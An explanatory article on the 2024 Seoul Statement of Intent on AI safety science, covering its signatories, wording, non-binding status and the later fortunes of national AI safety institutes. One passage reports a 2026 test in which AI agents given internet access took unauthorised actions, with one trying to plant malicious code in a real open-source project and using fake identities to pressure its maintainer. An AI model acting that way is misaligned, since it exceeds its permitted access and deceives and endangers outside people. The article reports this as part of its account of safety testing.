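# The Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science

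## Why the statement was written and who signed it

The Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science (the Seoul Statement) is a diplomatic text that the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. In it, they express an intention to work together on AI safety science, research that aims to measure and reduce the risks of AI systems by methods others can repeat, and an ambition to build an international network for that work. The text in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is about 430 words long and has three numbered paragraphs, the second with five sub-paragraphs.

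The Seoul Statement is an annex to the Seoul Declaration, a broader political text that the same leaders issued on the same day. The declaration also covers innovation, human rights, the environment and digital divides between countries. In its fourth paragraph, the leaders support efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and welcome the Seoul Statement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published both texts, with a third from the following day, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

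### What an AI safety institute is for

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks or writes guidance on them, usually without any power to regulate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three, in the UK, the US and Japan, as technical government institutions that had a clear remit for the safety of advanced AI, had no regulatory powers and centred their work on evaluations.

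An evaluation is a structured test used to judge an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or risks. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) described several kinds. Testers can put a fixed set of questions to many models and compare the answers. They can ask specialists to try to break a model's safeguards, which is called red-teaming. They can measure whether a model helps someone carry out a harmful task better than an ordinary web search would, or give a model tools such as a web browser and see what it can do on its own. In one early exercise, the institute put 101 microbiology questions to a set of language models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

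A government can use a result like that to track how fast a worrying skill is growing, but not to establish that a model is safe. The institute said that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe" and that it took no responsibility for companies' release decisions.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the fullest explanation of why governments wanted to run such tests themselves. The companies that built the leading models did most of the evaluations, with no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also touch on national security and need very sensitive knowledge, so the government believed that only governments could run them. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said of the companies, "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their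 own homework".

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported two criticisms that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made shortly before the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the UK institute could test a model only if the company agreed, and added that existing evaluation methods suited companies better than the public or regulators. The objection about access seems right as far as it goes. Public testers could judge results independently of the companies, but they still needed the companies' permission to access the models.

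### From Bletchley Park to the April 2024 agreements

The institute model is usually credited to the UK. Araujo and colleagues trace it to the "Foundation Model Taskforce" that the British government announced in April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, with around £100 million in funding. The US announced its own institute the same month.

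On 1 November 2023, the first day of the two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The next day, a smaller group of leaders met company executives to discuss testing, and the UK, as chair, issued a summary of what they had agreed. That summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is the Bletchley testing statement that the Seoul leaders later referred to. In it, governments and companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, and the governments said they planned to invest in their own testing capacity. The UK offered its new institute as its contribution and promised that the institute would help other countries develop their own capability.

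Some governments welcomed this more warmly than others, judging by the reactions the UK government collected that day. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the British and American institutes would work "in lockstep", and Singapore had already agreed a direct partnership with the UK institute. Germany was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute and looked forward to exploring cooperation. France pointed to programmes it already had. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

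The next steps were between pairs of governments. On 1 April 2024 Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding, which the two governments presented in the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024) as following through on Bletchley. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to:

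- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure
- carry out at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research and explore exchanges of staff
- share information across their activities, within the limits of national law and contracts

The two governments also said that they would seek similar arrangements with other countries.

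Four days later, at a meeting in Leuven, Belgium, the US and the EU reached a looser arrangement. According to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the US AI Safety Institute and the European AI Office, the European Commission's new body for AI, committed to a "Dialogue" to exchange scientific information on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), potential risks and technological trends. The first session did not take place until 11 July, after the Seoul summit, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute.

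Much of what the Seoul leaders later said about shared methods and information was therefore already in the British-American memorandum. But bilateral agreements were hard to extend to a larger group. Eleven parties would need 55 separate agreements to link every pair, so a common text took less work, even if it was vague.

### The leaders' session and the eleven signatories

The leaders met by video on 21 May 2024, with President Yoon Suk Yeol of the Republic of Korea and Sunak as co-chairs. The session lasted an hour and 42 minutes, and Japan's prime minister contributed a recorded message, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke for the United States, according to BTA's *South Korea AI Summit* (2024). The United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies)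 and representatives of AI companies also took part.

Yoon had widened the agenda from safety alone to safety, innovation and inclusivity. He also told the session that Korea would set up its own institute and join the network, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*.

The European Union and ten countries signed the Seoul Statement. Seven of the countries make up the G7 group of large advanced economies (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Germany, France and Italy), and the other three are Australia, Singapore and the Republic of Korea. Australia did not attend the session. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted that Australia took part "only in the outcome document".

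The signatories are the same ten countries, plus the EU, as in the Bletchley testing statement, because the hosts worked from the same invitation list, as the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Governments were therefore included because they had attended the Bletchley meeting on 2 November 2023, whether or not they had an institute to contribute. Even in October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted institutes or similar bodies in only seven of the eleven jurisdictions.

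The Bletchley testing statement lists ten companies alongside the governments: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. None of them appears in the Seoul statement, which is an agreement among governments about their own scientific work. In a separate document that day, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies made voluntary promises about managing the risks of their models. The Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI among them.

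It is not entirely clear whether anyone "signed" the Seoul Statement in the ordinary sense. In the text, the leaders "affirm", "commend" and "acknowledge", and the published version has no signature block. However, a note to editors in the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* states that it "has been signed by" the eleven. The UK government's page for the documents, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), uses "agreed by world leaders", while the Prime Minister of Canada said that he had "endorsed" the declaration. Since the leaders met by video and Australia was absent, "signed" probably means political agreement, though "signatories" is still the most convenient word for the eleven.

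### Who was outside

China is the most important country that did not sign. A Chinese vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit there, but China was absent on the second day and did not join the testing agreement, as the news site Rappler reported at the time. Landi (2024), in *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests*, called China "notably absent" from the Seoul agreement and from the virtual meeting.

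China did not sign the Seoul Statement. According to CSIS, the hosts invited it only to the ministers' meeting the following day, so its absence is poor evidence of the Chinese government's view of the text.

At that second meeting, held in person in Seoul on 22 May, ministers adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. People often confuse it with the Seoul Statement because both come from the same summit and both mention cooperation between AI safety institutes. But the ministers mainly wanted to work out thresholds at which the risks from a model would count as severe, for example because it could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU for the Ministerial Statement, including all ten countries of the Seoul Statement and 17 others: Chile, India,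 Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

China is not on this list either, although its officials took part in the day's discussions, so its absence is harder to explain by who was invited. Some accounts get this wrong. *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, says Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement, but the official list does not include China.

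| Document | Date | Parties | Main subject | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Risks of advanced AI | Yes |
| Bletchley testing statement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Testing new models | No |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | No |
| Seoul Statement (annex) | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | AI safety science and a network | No |
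| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies | Companies' own risk management | One company, Zhipu.ai |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Thresholds for severe risk | No |

### Whose network?

The British and American governments each announced the network on 21 May, and each presented itself as the leader. The UK government said the network would bring together institutions "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute" that had been created since Britain launched the first one. Donelan said other nations had "followed this call to arms by establishing their own".

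In Washington, Raimondo announced the network alongside a strategy for the US institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* credits the Seoul Statement with a "foundational understanding" on which to build, but describes the network as an expansion of the US institute's own partnerships with the institutes of the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the European AI Office. Raimondo also gave a reason for choosing partners that was not in the British announcement. She wanted the rules on AI to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", so it seems very unlikely that she had China in mind as a member.

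The British account of the statement's origins is stronger than the American one. The UK had the first taskforce and hosted the first summit, and CSIS credits the Korean and British organisers with securing the Seoul Statement. But the American announcement, unlike the British one, included a plan for the US institute to convene its counterparts in the San Francisco area later that year.

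## What the text commits the signatories to

The Seoul Statement describes the network that the British and American governments announced on 21 May only as a "shared ambition". It places no legal duty on the leaders, and the strength of their political promises varies from paragraph to paragraph, depending on the verb used. The table follows the wording that the UK government published.

| Paragraph | Verb | Action or subject | Qualifier |
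|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "affirm" | The importance of working together on AI safety science, and of safety to responsible innovation | "based in openness, transparency, and reciprocity" |
| 2 | "commend" | Work to create or expand public institutions, including AI safety institutes | "for commercially and publicly available AI systems" |
| 2.1 | "acknowledge", "recognise" | The need for reliable, reproducible evidence, and the role of scientific inquiry | None |
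| 2.2 | "affirm our intention" | Using common scientific assessments to guide and align policies | "where appropriate", "in line with our governance frameworks" |
| 2.3 | "express our shared intent to take steps toward" | A common scientific understanding and compatible methods | "on aspects of AI safety", "endeavouring to promote" |
| 2.4 | "may include" | Seven kinds of joint work | "as appropriate", "where appropriate" |
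| 2.5 | "intend to" | Coordinating efforts, including on priorities, progress reports and standards | None |
| 3 | "articulate our shared ambition", "look forward to" | An international network and further cooperation | "among key partners" |

### Clause by clause

In paragraphs 1, 2 and 2.1, the leaders give opinions about cooperation, institutes and evidence, and a government could honour all three paragraphs without doing anything new.

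The statement first addresses future action in 2.2, where the leaders say they intend to use shared assessments of the science. They name one, the International AI Safety Report, in which an international group of experts reviews the evidence on AI risks. They want such assessments to "guide and align" their policies. That is an ambitious aim for eleven governments, and they qualified it twice. The EU was bringing in a binding law on AI, while most of the other signatories' institutes had no regulatory role. One qualifier, "in line with our governance frameworks", meant that neither side had to bring its approach closer to the other's.

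In 2.3 the leaders say they want the institutes' methods to be complementary and interoperable. Complementary methods cover different ground, so that institutes do not build the same tests. Methods are interoperable if one institute can understand and use another's results. Interoperability was a problem in 2024. Courtney Lang, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, pointed out that there was no consensus on the difference between a "frontier", an "advanced" and a "general purpose" model, or on what counted as red-teaming. If one institute uses "red-teaming" to mean two employees attacking a model's safeguards for an afternoon, and another uses it to mean a month of work by specialists, neither can do much with the other's results. The leaders promised only to take steps towards solving this problem.

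Paragraph 2.4 is the closest thing in the text to a work plan. The steps "may include" making use of existing initiatives, and also:

- Strengthening each other's capacity for research, testing and guidance. An established institute might lend staff to a new one or train its testers.
- Sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks, "as appropriate". An institute might warn its counterparts that a model's safeguards fail when people write to it in a particular language.
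- Monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. Institutes would record what goes wrong once people are using a system, such as a wave of fraud, and compare their records. They would need a common definition of an incident, which the leaders did not supply.
- Exchanging or jointly creating evaluations, data sets and the criteria that go with them, "where appropriate". Two institutes could then put the same questions to a model and score the answers by the same rules.
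- Setting up shared technical resources, such as computing power or software for running tests. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) mentions two existing toolkits for testing language models, the UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, that would fit this description.
- Promoting research security. Institutes would protect test questions, unreleased models and dangerous findings from theft and leaks.

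"May include" applies to the whole list, so a signatory could skip any item. The last item is also in tension with some of the others, because the more dangerous a finding is, the stronger the security argument for not sharing it with other countries.

The wording of 2.5 is a little firmer. The leaders "intend to coordinate", with no "where appropriate", and they list "report progress" as one of the purposes. That is the closest they came to letting outsiders check on them, but they did not specify who would report, to whom or how often.

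### What the leaders left out

The text has no deadlines, not even a date for a first meeting. It has no budget or secretariat (permanent staff to organise the work), so any joint project would depend on institutes volunteering people and money.

The Seoul Statement has no membership rules. In paragraph 3 the leaders say they want a network among "key partners", but they do not identify those partners or name themselves as members. When the US government confirmed the initial members in September 2024, the list included Kenya, which had not signed the Statement, and left out Germany and Italy, which had. CSIS noted that the text also did not indicate how the network would choose leaders or vote. By default, that left members to decide by consensus or opt in to the projects they liked.

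The most important omission is a duty to test models. Signatories also don't have to create an institute or make companies hand over their systems. Such duties would have been awkward for the governments that had no institute, and for institutes that depended on companies for access.

### "Commercially and publicly available AI systems"

In paragraph 2, the leaders praise institutions that work on safety "for commercially and publicly available AI systems". If this phrase limited the whole statement, it would exclude models not yet released, models companies use only in-house, and military systems.

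That reading is probably wrong for models awaiting release. The phrase appears in a sentence about work already under way, and the leaders do not repeat it in the paragraphs on cooperation, which refer only to "models" and "AI safety". They use it again in the Seoul Declaration, as published by the UK government, where a passage on the environment mentions the "life-cycle" of such systems, which starts well before release. It looks like a stock phrase for civilian products. Limiting it to released models would also fit the institutes badly, because the UK government gave its own institute a mission covering "advanced AI" in general, and CSIS describes testing models before deployment as part of an institute's job. A model that a company never means to sell is a harder case, because it does not fit the phrase comfortably and the leaders did not clearly include such models anywhere else.

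The exclusion of military systems is more plausible, because governments were dealing with those elsewhere. The US had led a separate political declaration on the military use of AI, and Wang, in the South China Morning Post, named eight of the other nine Seoul countries among the 45 that joined it. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* (2024) reports that a summit in South Korea in September 2024 announced a non-binding "blueprint for action" on the same subject. Civilian texts also normally leave out military uses. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* notes that the most wide-ranging rules on AI explicitly exempt them. Still, one phrase in a sentence of praise is weak evidence, and it does not settle how the statement applies when an army buys a commercial model.

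### A political text, not a treaty

The Seoul Statement does not specify whether it is legally binding. Many non-binding documents include a sentence on this, and without one, lawyers have to work out what the governments intended. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) describes an approach that a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had provisionally adopted, in which lawyers should weigh all the elements together and no single one is enough. Committee members also stressed the circumstances in which governments adopted a text and their conduct afterwards.

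The wording strongly suggests that the statement is not legally binding. Governments that draft in English keep certain words for treaties. *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, by the treaty lawyer Hill (2024), has a table that lists "shall", "agree" and "obligations" as terms for treaties, and "will" and "commitments" as terms for non-binding texts. The Seoul leaders avoided "shall", "agree" and even "will". US government guidance suggests "intend to" for non-binding documents, and 2.5 uses that verb. The title also suggests a non-binding text, since the US Department of Energy's *International Agreement* gives a "Statement of Intent" as an example of an informal arrangement with no legal force.

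Under the US regulation *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023), very general terms with no objective criteria for judging performance usually reflect "an intent not to be bound". The regulation's example is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system". The Seoul Statement's promise to take steps towards a common understanding of aspects of AI safety would be about as hard to enforce. The leaders chose not to write a treaty, although the same regulation treats scientific cooperation and the exchange of information as possible subjects for a binding agreement.

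The statement's non-binding form also helps to explain why it contains no funding pledge. US officials told the International Law Commission in *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice* that cooperation generally needs a binding text if it creates obligations to pay costs or allocates intellectual property. That only partly excuses the omission, since governments can name a sum they plan to spend without binding themselves to spend it.

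The statement can still have value despite these limits. The American regulation's example of a document with political or moral weight but no legal force is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which dissidents in the Soviet bloc quoted against their own governments for years. The Final Act's human rights passages were definite enough to quote in this way, but much less of the Seoul Statement is.

### The Bletchley wording and a worked example

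In paragraph 1, the Seoul leaders "acknowledge" the Bletchley testing statement but do not repeat its main points. In that statement, which the UK government published in 2023, governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries. The tests should cover national security, public safety and serious harms to society, and take place before and after deployment. Governments "will plan to" share the outcomes, where they can do so safely, with other countries where the model will be deployed.

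The Seoul Statement has no equivalent of these passages. It mentions testing only as something institutes do and as a capacity to strengthen. It goes further than the Bletchley testing statement on joint scientific work, since the Bletchley statement includes shared methods and staff exchanges but no network or incident monitoring.

Suppose the American institute tests an unreleased model from an American company and finds that it can guide an unskilled user through a serious cyberattack. The company plans to offer the model in France and Japan, but not in Korea for now. Must the institute tell the French, Japanese and Korean governments?

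The Seoul Statement does not require the American institute to tell the other signatories about a risk it finds in a model during laboratory testing. Sharing information about a model's risks is one of the steps that cooperation "may include", and only "as appropriate", which the American government would judge for itself. The item on incidents does not clearly apply, because nothing has yet happened outside a laboratory. The item on research security gives the institute a defensible reason to stay silent, since a detailed report could also serve as instructions for an attack.

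The Bletchley testing statement creates a stronger expectation of sharing than the Seoul Statement, but for fewer countries. The American government would plan to share the result with France and Japan because the model would be released there, and the words "will be deployed" suggest that they should be told beforehand. It would have no duty to share, however, and could refuse if it judged sharing unsafe. Korea would have no particular claim to the result. Under the Seoul Statement, all three countries are partners that the institute might choose to inform.

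The institute would probably compromise, for example by telling its counterparts how serious the result was and how it ran the test, but withholding the prompts that worked. Its contract with the company might limit even that. CSIS warned that institutes could face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models.

### What the British government announced

The UK government's press release used much firmer language than the Seoul Statement. It said a "new agreement" had "committed nations to work together to launch an international network", but the leaders had only stated an ambition to develop one. It also promised that the work "will include" sharing information about models and monitoring harms. The Seoul Statement says "may include", and qualifies the sharing of information with "as appropriate".

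"Committed" is defensible, since a commitment can be purely political. "Agreement" is an odder choice, because the UK government has told the United Nations that it reserves that word for treaties. But the British were not alone in treating the network as more or less decided. The Australian Department of Industry (2024) described "a commitment to engage through an international network of safety institutes" and added that Australia would join. This suggests that the governments' intentions to form a network were firmer than their wording, though it is little evidence of what they would share within it.

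### Was the looseness useful?

Lang, at the Atlantic Council, called the statement "a necessary first step". She expected it to help institutes agree on concepts and testing methods, learn from each other's findings, pool expertise and data, and perhaps train people. Most of this matches the activities in 2.4, if those are read as possibilities. But she went too far in writing that the statement "establishes" a network, which it does not, and that it "enables" information to cross borders. The British and American institutes had already arranged to share information under their April memorandum, and the Seoul Statement gave nobody a new legal power to do so.

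There is a decent case that the vagueness was an advantage, though Lang did not make it. The US government told the International Law Commission in a submission that flexibility is a principal benefit of non-binding texts, because governments can record a shared understanding with few formalities. An American president can agree to such a text without approval from Congress. The eleven signatories also had very different institutions. Some had no AI safety institute, and the EU's AI Office was a regulator as well as a technical body. A duty to test models or share results would probably have delayed some signatories or kept them out.

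The main criticism came from Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson at CSIS, who wrote in October 2024 that the statement "does not define specific goals or mechanisms". They also put nine questions to the network's members about priorities, deliverables, dates, leadership and membership. They were right that the statement defines no specific mechanisms, but slightly harsh about goals, because interoperable methods and international standards are goals, even though the text gives no way to tell when the institutes have reached them. Microsoft paid for the CSIS work, and big AI companies stand to gain from the common testing methods it recommended, which is a reason to treat the recommendations with some care. Anyone can still check the criticism against the text.

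The two assessments overlap. Lang also wanted the signatories to choose priorities, with ways of measuring the risks of advanced models near the top, and CSIS called the statement "a good start". It seems reasonable that the leaders left the activities in 2.4 open, since most of the institutes were so new. The lack of any date is harder to excuse, because governments can hold a first meeting without a treaty or a fully staffed institute, and the American government was already planning such a meeting.

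## The institutes that existed or were announced in May 2024

On 21 May 2024, four of the eleven signatories (the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore) had working institutes. The EU had formally created its AI Office but was still organising it. Canada and the Republic of Korea had only announced institutes, and Australia, France, Germany and Italy had none. Araujo and colleagues also counted seven bodies that October, but they included a new French centre and left out Korea.

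| Institute | Announced | Began work | Host | Tested models by 21 May 2024? | Regulatory power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | November 2023, from an earlier taskforce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Yes | No |
| US | November 2023 | Early 2024 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Planned, no published results | No |
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No | No |
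| Singapore | May 2024 | 2022, as a research centre | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Unclear | No |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | Federal innovation ministry | No | No |
| Republic of Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | No | No |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | June 2024 | European Commission | No | Yes, under the AI Act |

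### The four at work

The British institute was well ahead of the others. It took over its team and its chair, Ian Hogarth, from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months learning to evaluate models, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its first job was to set up tests that could be run before companies released their next models. By May 2024 it had tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, how well they acted on their own and how easily users could get round their safeguards. Araujo and colleagues found that, of the first three institutes, only the British one had published significant work on actual evaluations.

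Sources describe its budget differently. Araujo and colleagues treat the £100 million as its funding until 2030. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 survey by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a similar sum as the initial investment, with a promise to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. The second account fits later figures better. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) puts the American body's $10 million a year at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the UK.

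The American institute had a director, around a dozen staff and $10 million for 2024/25. In April 2024 it had hired Paul Christiano, who pioneered a widely used method of training models on human feedback, as its head of AI safety. On the day of the summit it published a strategy whose three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support coordination. The institute planned to test models before release, but it had not yet published any results, and it did not sign access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024.

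Japan's institute opened in February 2024 inside an agency of the economy ministry, with no clear published budget. Its tasks were to survey AI safety, examine evaluation methods and help write standards. It had announced that it would do no research and development, and planned to use other institutes' research and tests. Japan therefore had more to gain than most signatories from the exchange of evaluations that the Seoul Statement mentions as a possibility. The institute published guides to evaluation and red-teaming in September 2024.

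In May 2024 Singapore gave the title of AI Safety Institute to the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre that had opened in 2022 with S$50 million (about US$37 million). The centre worked on testing, safer model design and ways to show that content was generated by AI. The Centre for Future Generations reported that Singapore had red-teamed a leading model by September 2024, so reusing an existing centre does not seem to have slowed it down. Araujo and colleagues thought there was too little information to tell whether the centre had become an institute like the British one.

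### Two promises

In April 2024 the Canadian government announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. On 20 May, the day before the summit, Canada and the UK published a partnership on AI safety that included the planned institute and covered staff exchanges and shared computing power. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (the Canadian CAISI) opened in November 2024. Its budget of about C$10 million a year was smaller than the American institute's, but legislators did not have to renew it every year.

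The Korean institute, which President Yoon had announced only at the summit, opened in November 2024 at a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. A Korean AI law that took effect in January 2026 also provides for such an institute.

*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, September 2026) lists the institutes of Japan, Singapore, Canada and Korea among the established ones.

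### A regulator among research bodies

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision in January 2024, announced its leadership on 29 May and had its units in place in June. The office started with €46.5 million from existing budgets. Its main task is to enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, to which member governments gave final approval on the same day as the Seoul summit. The office also draws up codes of practice and evaluates general-purpose models for "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

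The Centre for Future Generations argued that the office "is not an AI Safety Institute". In its view, the Commission gave the office an institute's duties as an afterthought when the governments announced the network. More than 100 days after its launch, the office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist, whereas the American institute had hired Christiano 74 days into its set-up. Araujo and colleagues judged the office more favourably because it had a safety unit, planned evaluations and worked directly with other institutes. The vacancies are a weak argument, since new offices often hire slowly. The office's power to enforce a law is a more lasting difference between it and the institutes.

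The British, American and Japanese institutes had to negotiate for access to unreleased models. Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes' place in government helped, because a company that refused might face stricter rules later. Some companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work. In either case, a company could stop cooperating. Wählisch points out that an institute could lose its access if it criticises a company too forcefully, and that the company can mention government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found.

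The AI Office depends less on companies' goodwill. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission demand information from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. These powers could make cooperation with the other institutes harder. If the American institute finds a serious weakness in a model that a company has shown it voluntarily, passing the result to the AI Office may help the Commission build a case against that company. The company may then hesitate to give the American institute access again. The Centre for Future Generations expected the office's double role to make it harder to win companies' trust, and companies might also become wary of anyone who shares information with the office.

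The institutes also differed in what they could offer each other. Araujo and colleagues expected the UK and the US to develop new tests, and Japan, and perhaps the EU and Canada, to use them. This forecast was reasonable given the money and staff available in 2024, and it meant that early cooperation would depend heavily on the UK and US governments.

### The common pattern and its critics

Despite these differences, the British, American and Japanese institutes all combined research with work on standards and cooperation with other governments, Araujo and colleagues found. They were also small and specialised. The study collected three criticisms of this model:

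- The institutes might specialise too narrowly, and neglect fairness and bias on one side or innovation and competitiveness on the other.
- They might duplicate existing institutions, especially those that develop standards.
- They worked closely with industry, which was productive but might affect their impartiality.

Araujo and colleagues also saw advantages in the institutes' narrow role. They thought a small body without regulatory powers could move quickly and avoid some of the political trouble that comes with regulating a major industry. The political expectation now looks mistaken, because within eight months of their study, new governments in London and Washington had renamed both leading institutes and changed their purpose.

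### From safety to security in the UK

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

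Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the November 2023 announcement, in which the UK government promised to explore "all the risks", including "social harms like bias and misinformation". The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the narrower scope would leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

Kyle was more accurate about the testing than about the remit. The institute had tested four areas by May 2024, and bias was not among them, so the government mostly gave up a promise that the institute had done little to carry out. Since the name change, the AI Security Institute has also worked on topics other than weapons and hacking, publishing a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people.

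In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's test of their hacking skills. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. Wählisch notes that the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it, though he credits the staff with finding and disclosing the failure themselves.

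In October the government responded to growing concern about AI by pledging an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A month earlier, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) had announced that Leung, one of the institute's early recruits from OpenAI, had been promoted to Vice-Chair. The institute still has no power to delay a release or make a company strengthen its safeguards. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

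### Two new names in Washington

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". NIST (2025) explained that month that the center would stay inside the agency and serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research.

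The centre's evaluations would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The centre would also look for foreign influence through "adversaries' AI systems" and defend American companies against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. This last task is awkward for a body meant to work with the EU AI Office, which enforces that kind of regulation.

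According to CIO Dive, Lutnick's reason was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and had limited innovators. This was an odd complaint about the institute, which had no power to regulate and issued only voluntary guidance.

Critics and supporters disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Writing for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. MacKenzie's account fits the testing, because the institute was already working on the misuse of models before the change. Carvao seems right about priorities, especially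 for risks that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as a future model escaping human control.

The second renaming changed much less. By October 2026 the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The description of the body's role on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

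The centre's leadership has been much less stable than its role. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, ABC News reported, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. An unnamed White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Department of Commerce and wanted the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

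Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The arrangement is known mainly from anonymous officials, so both sides are guessing. The centre had already stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

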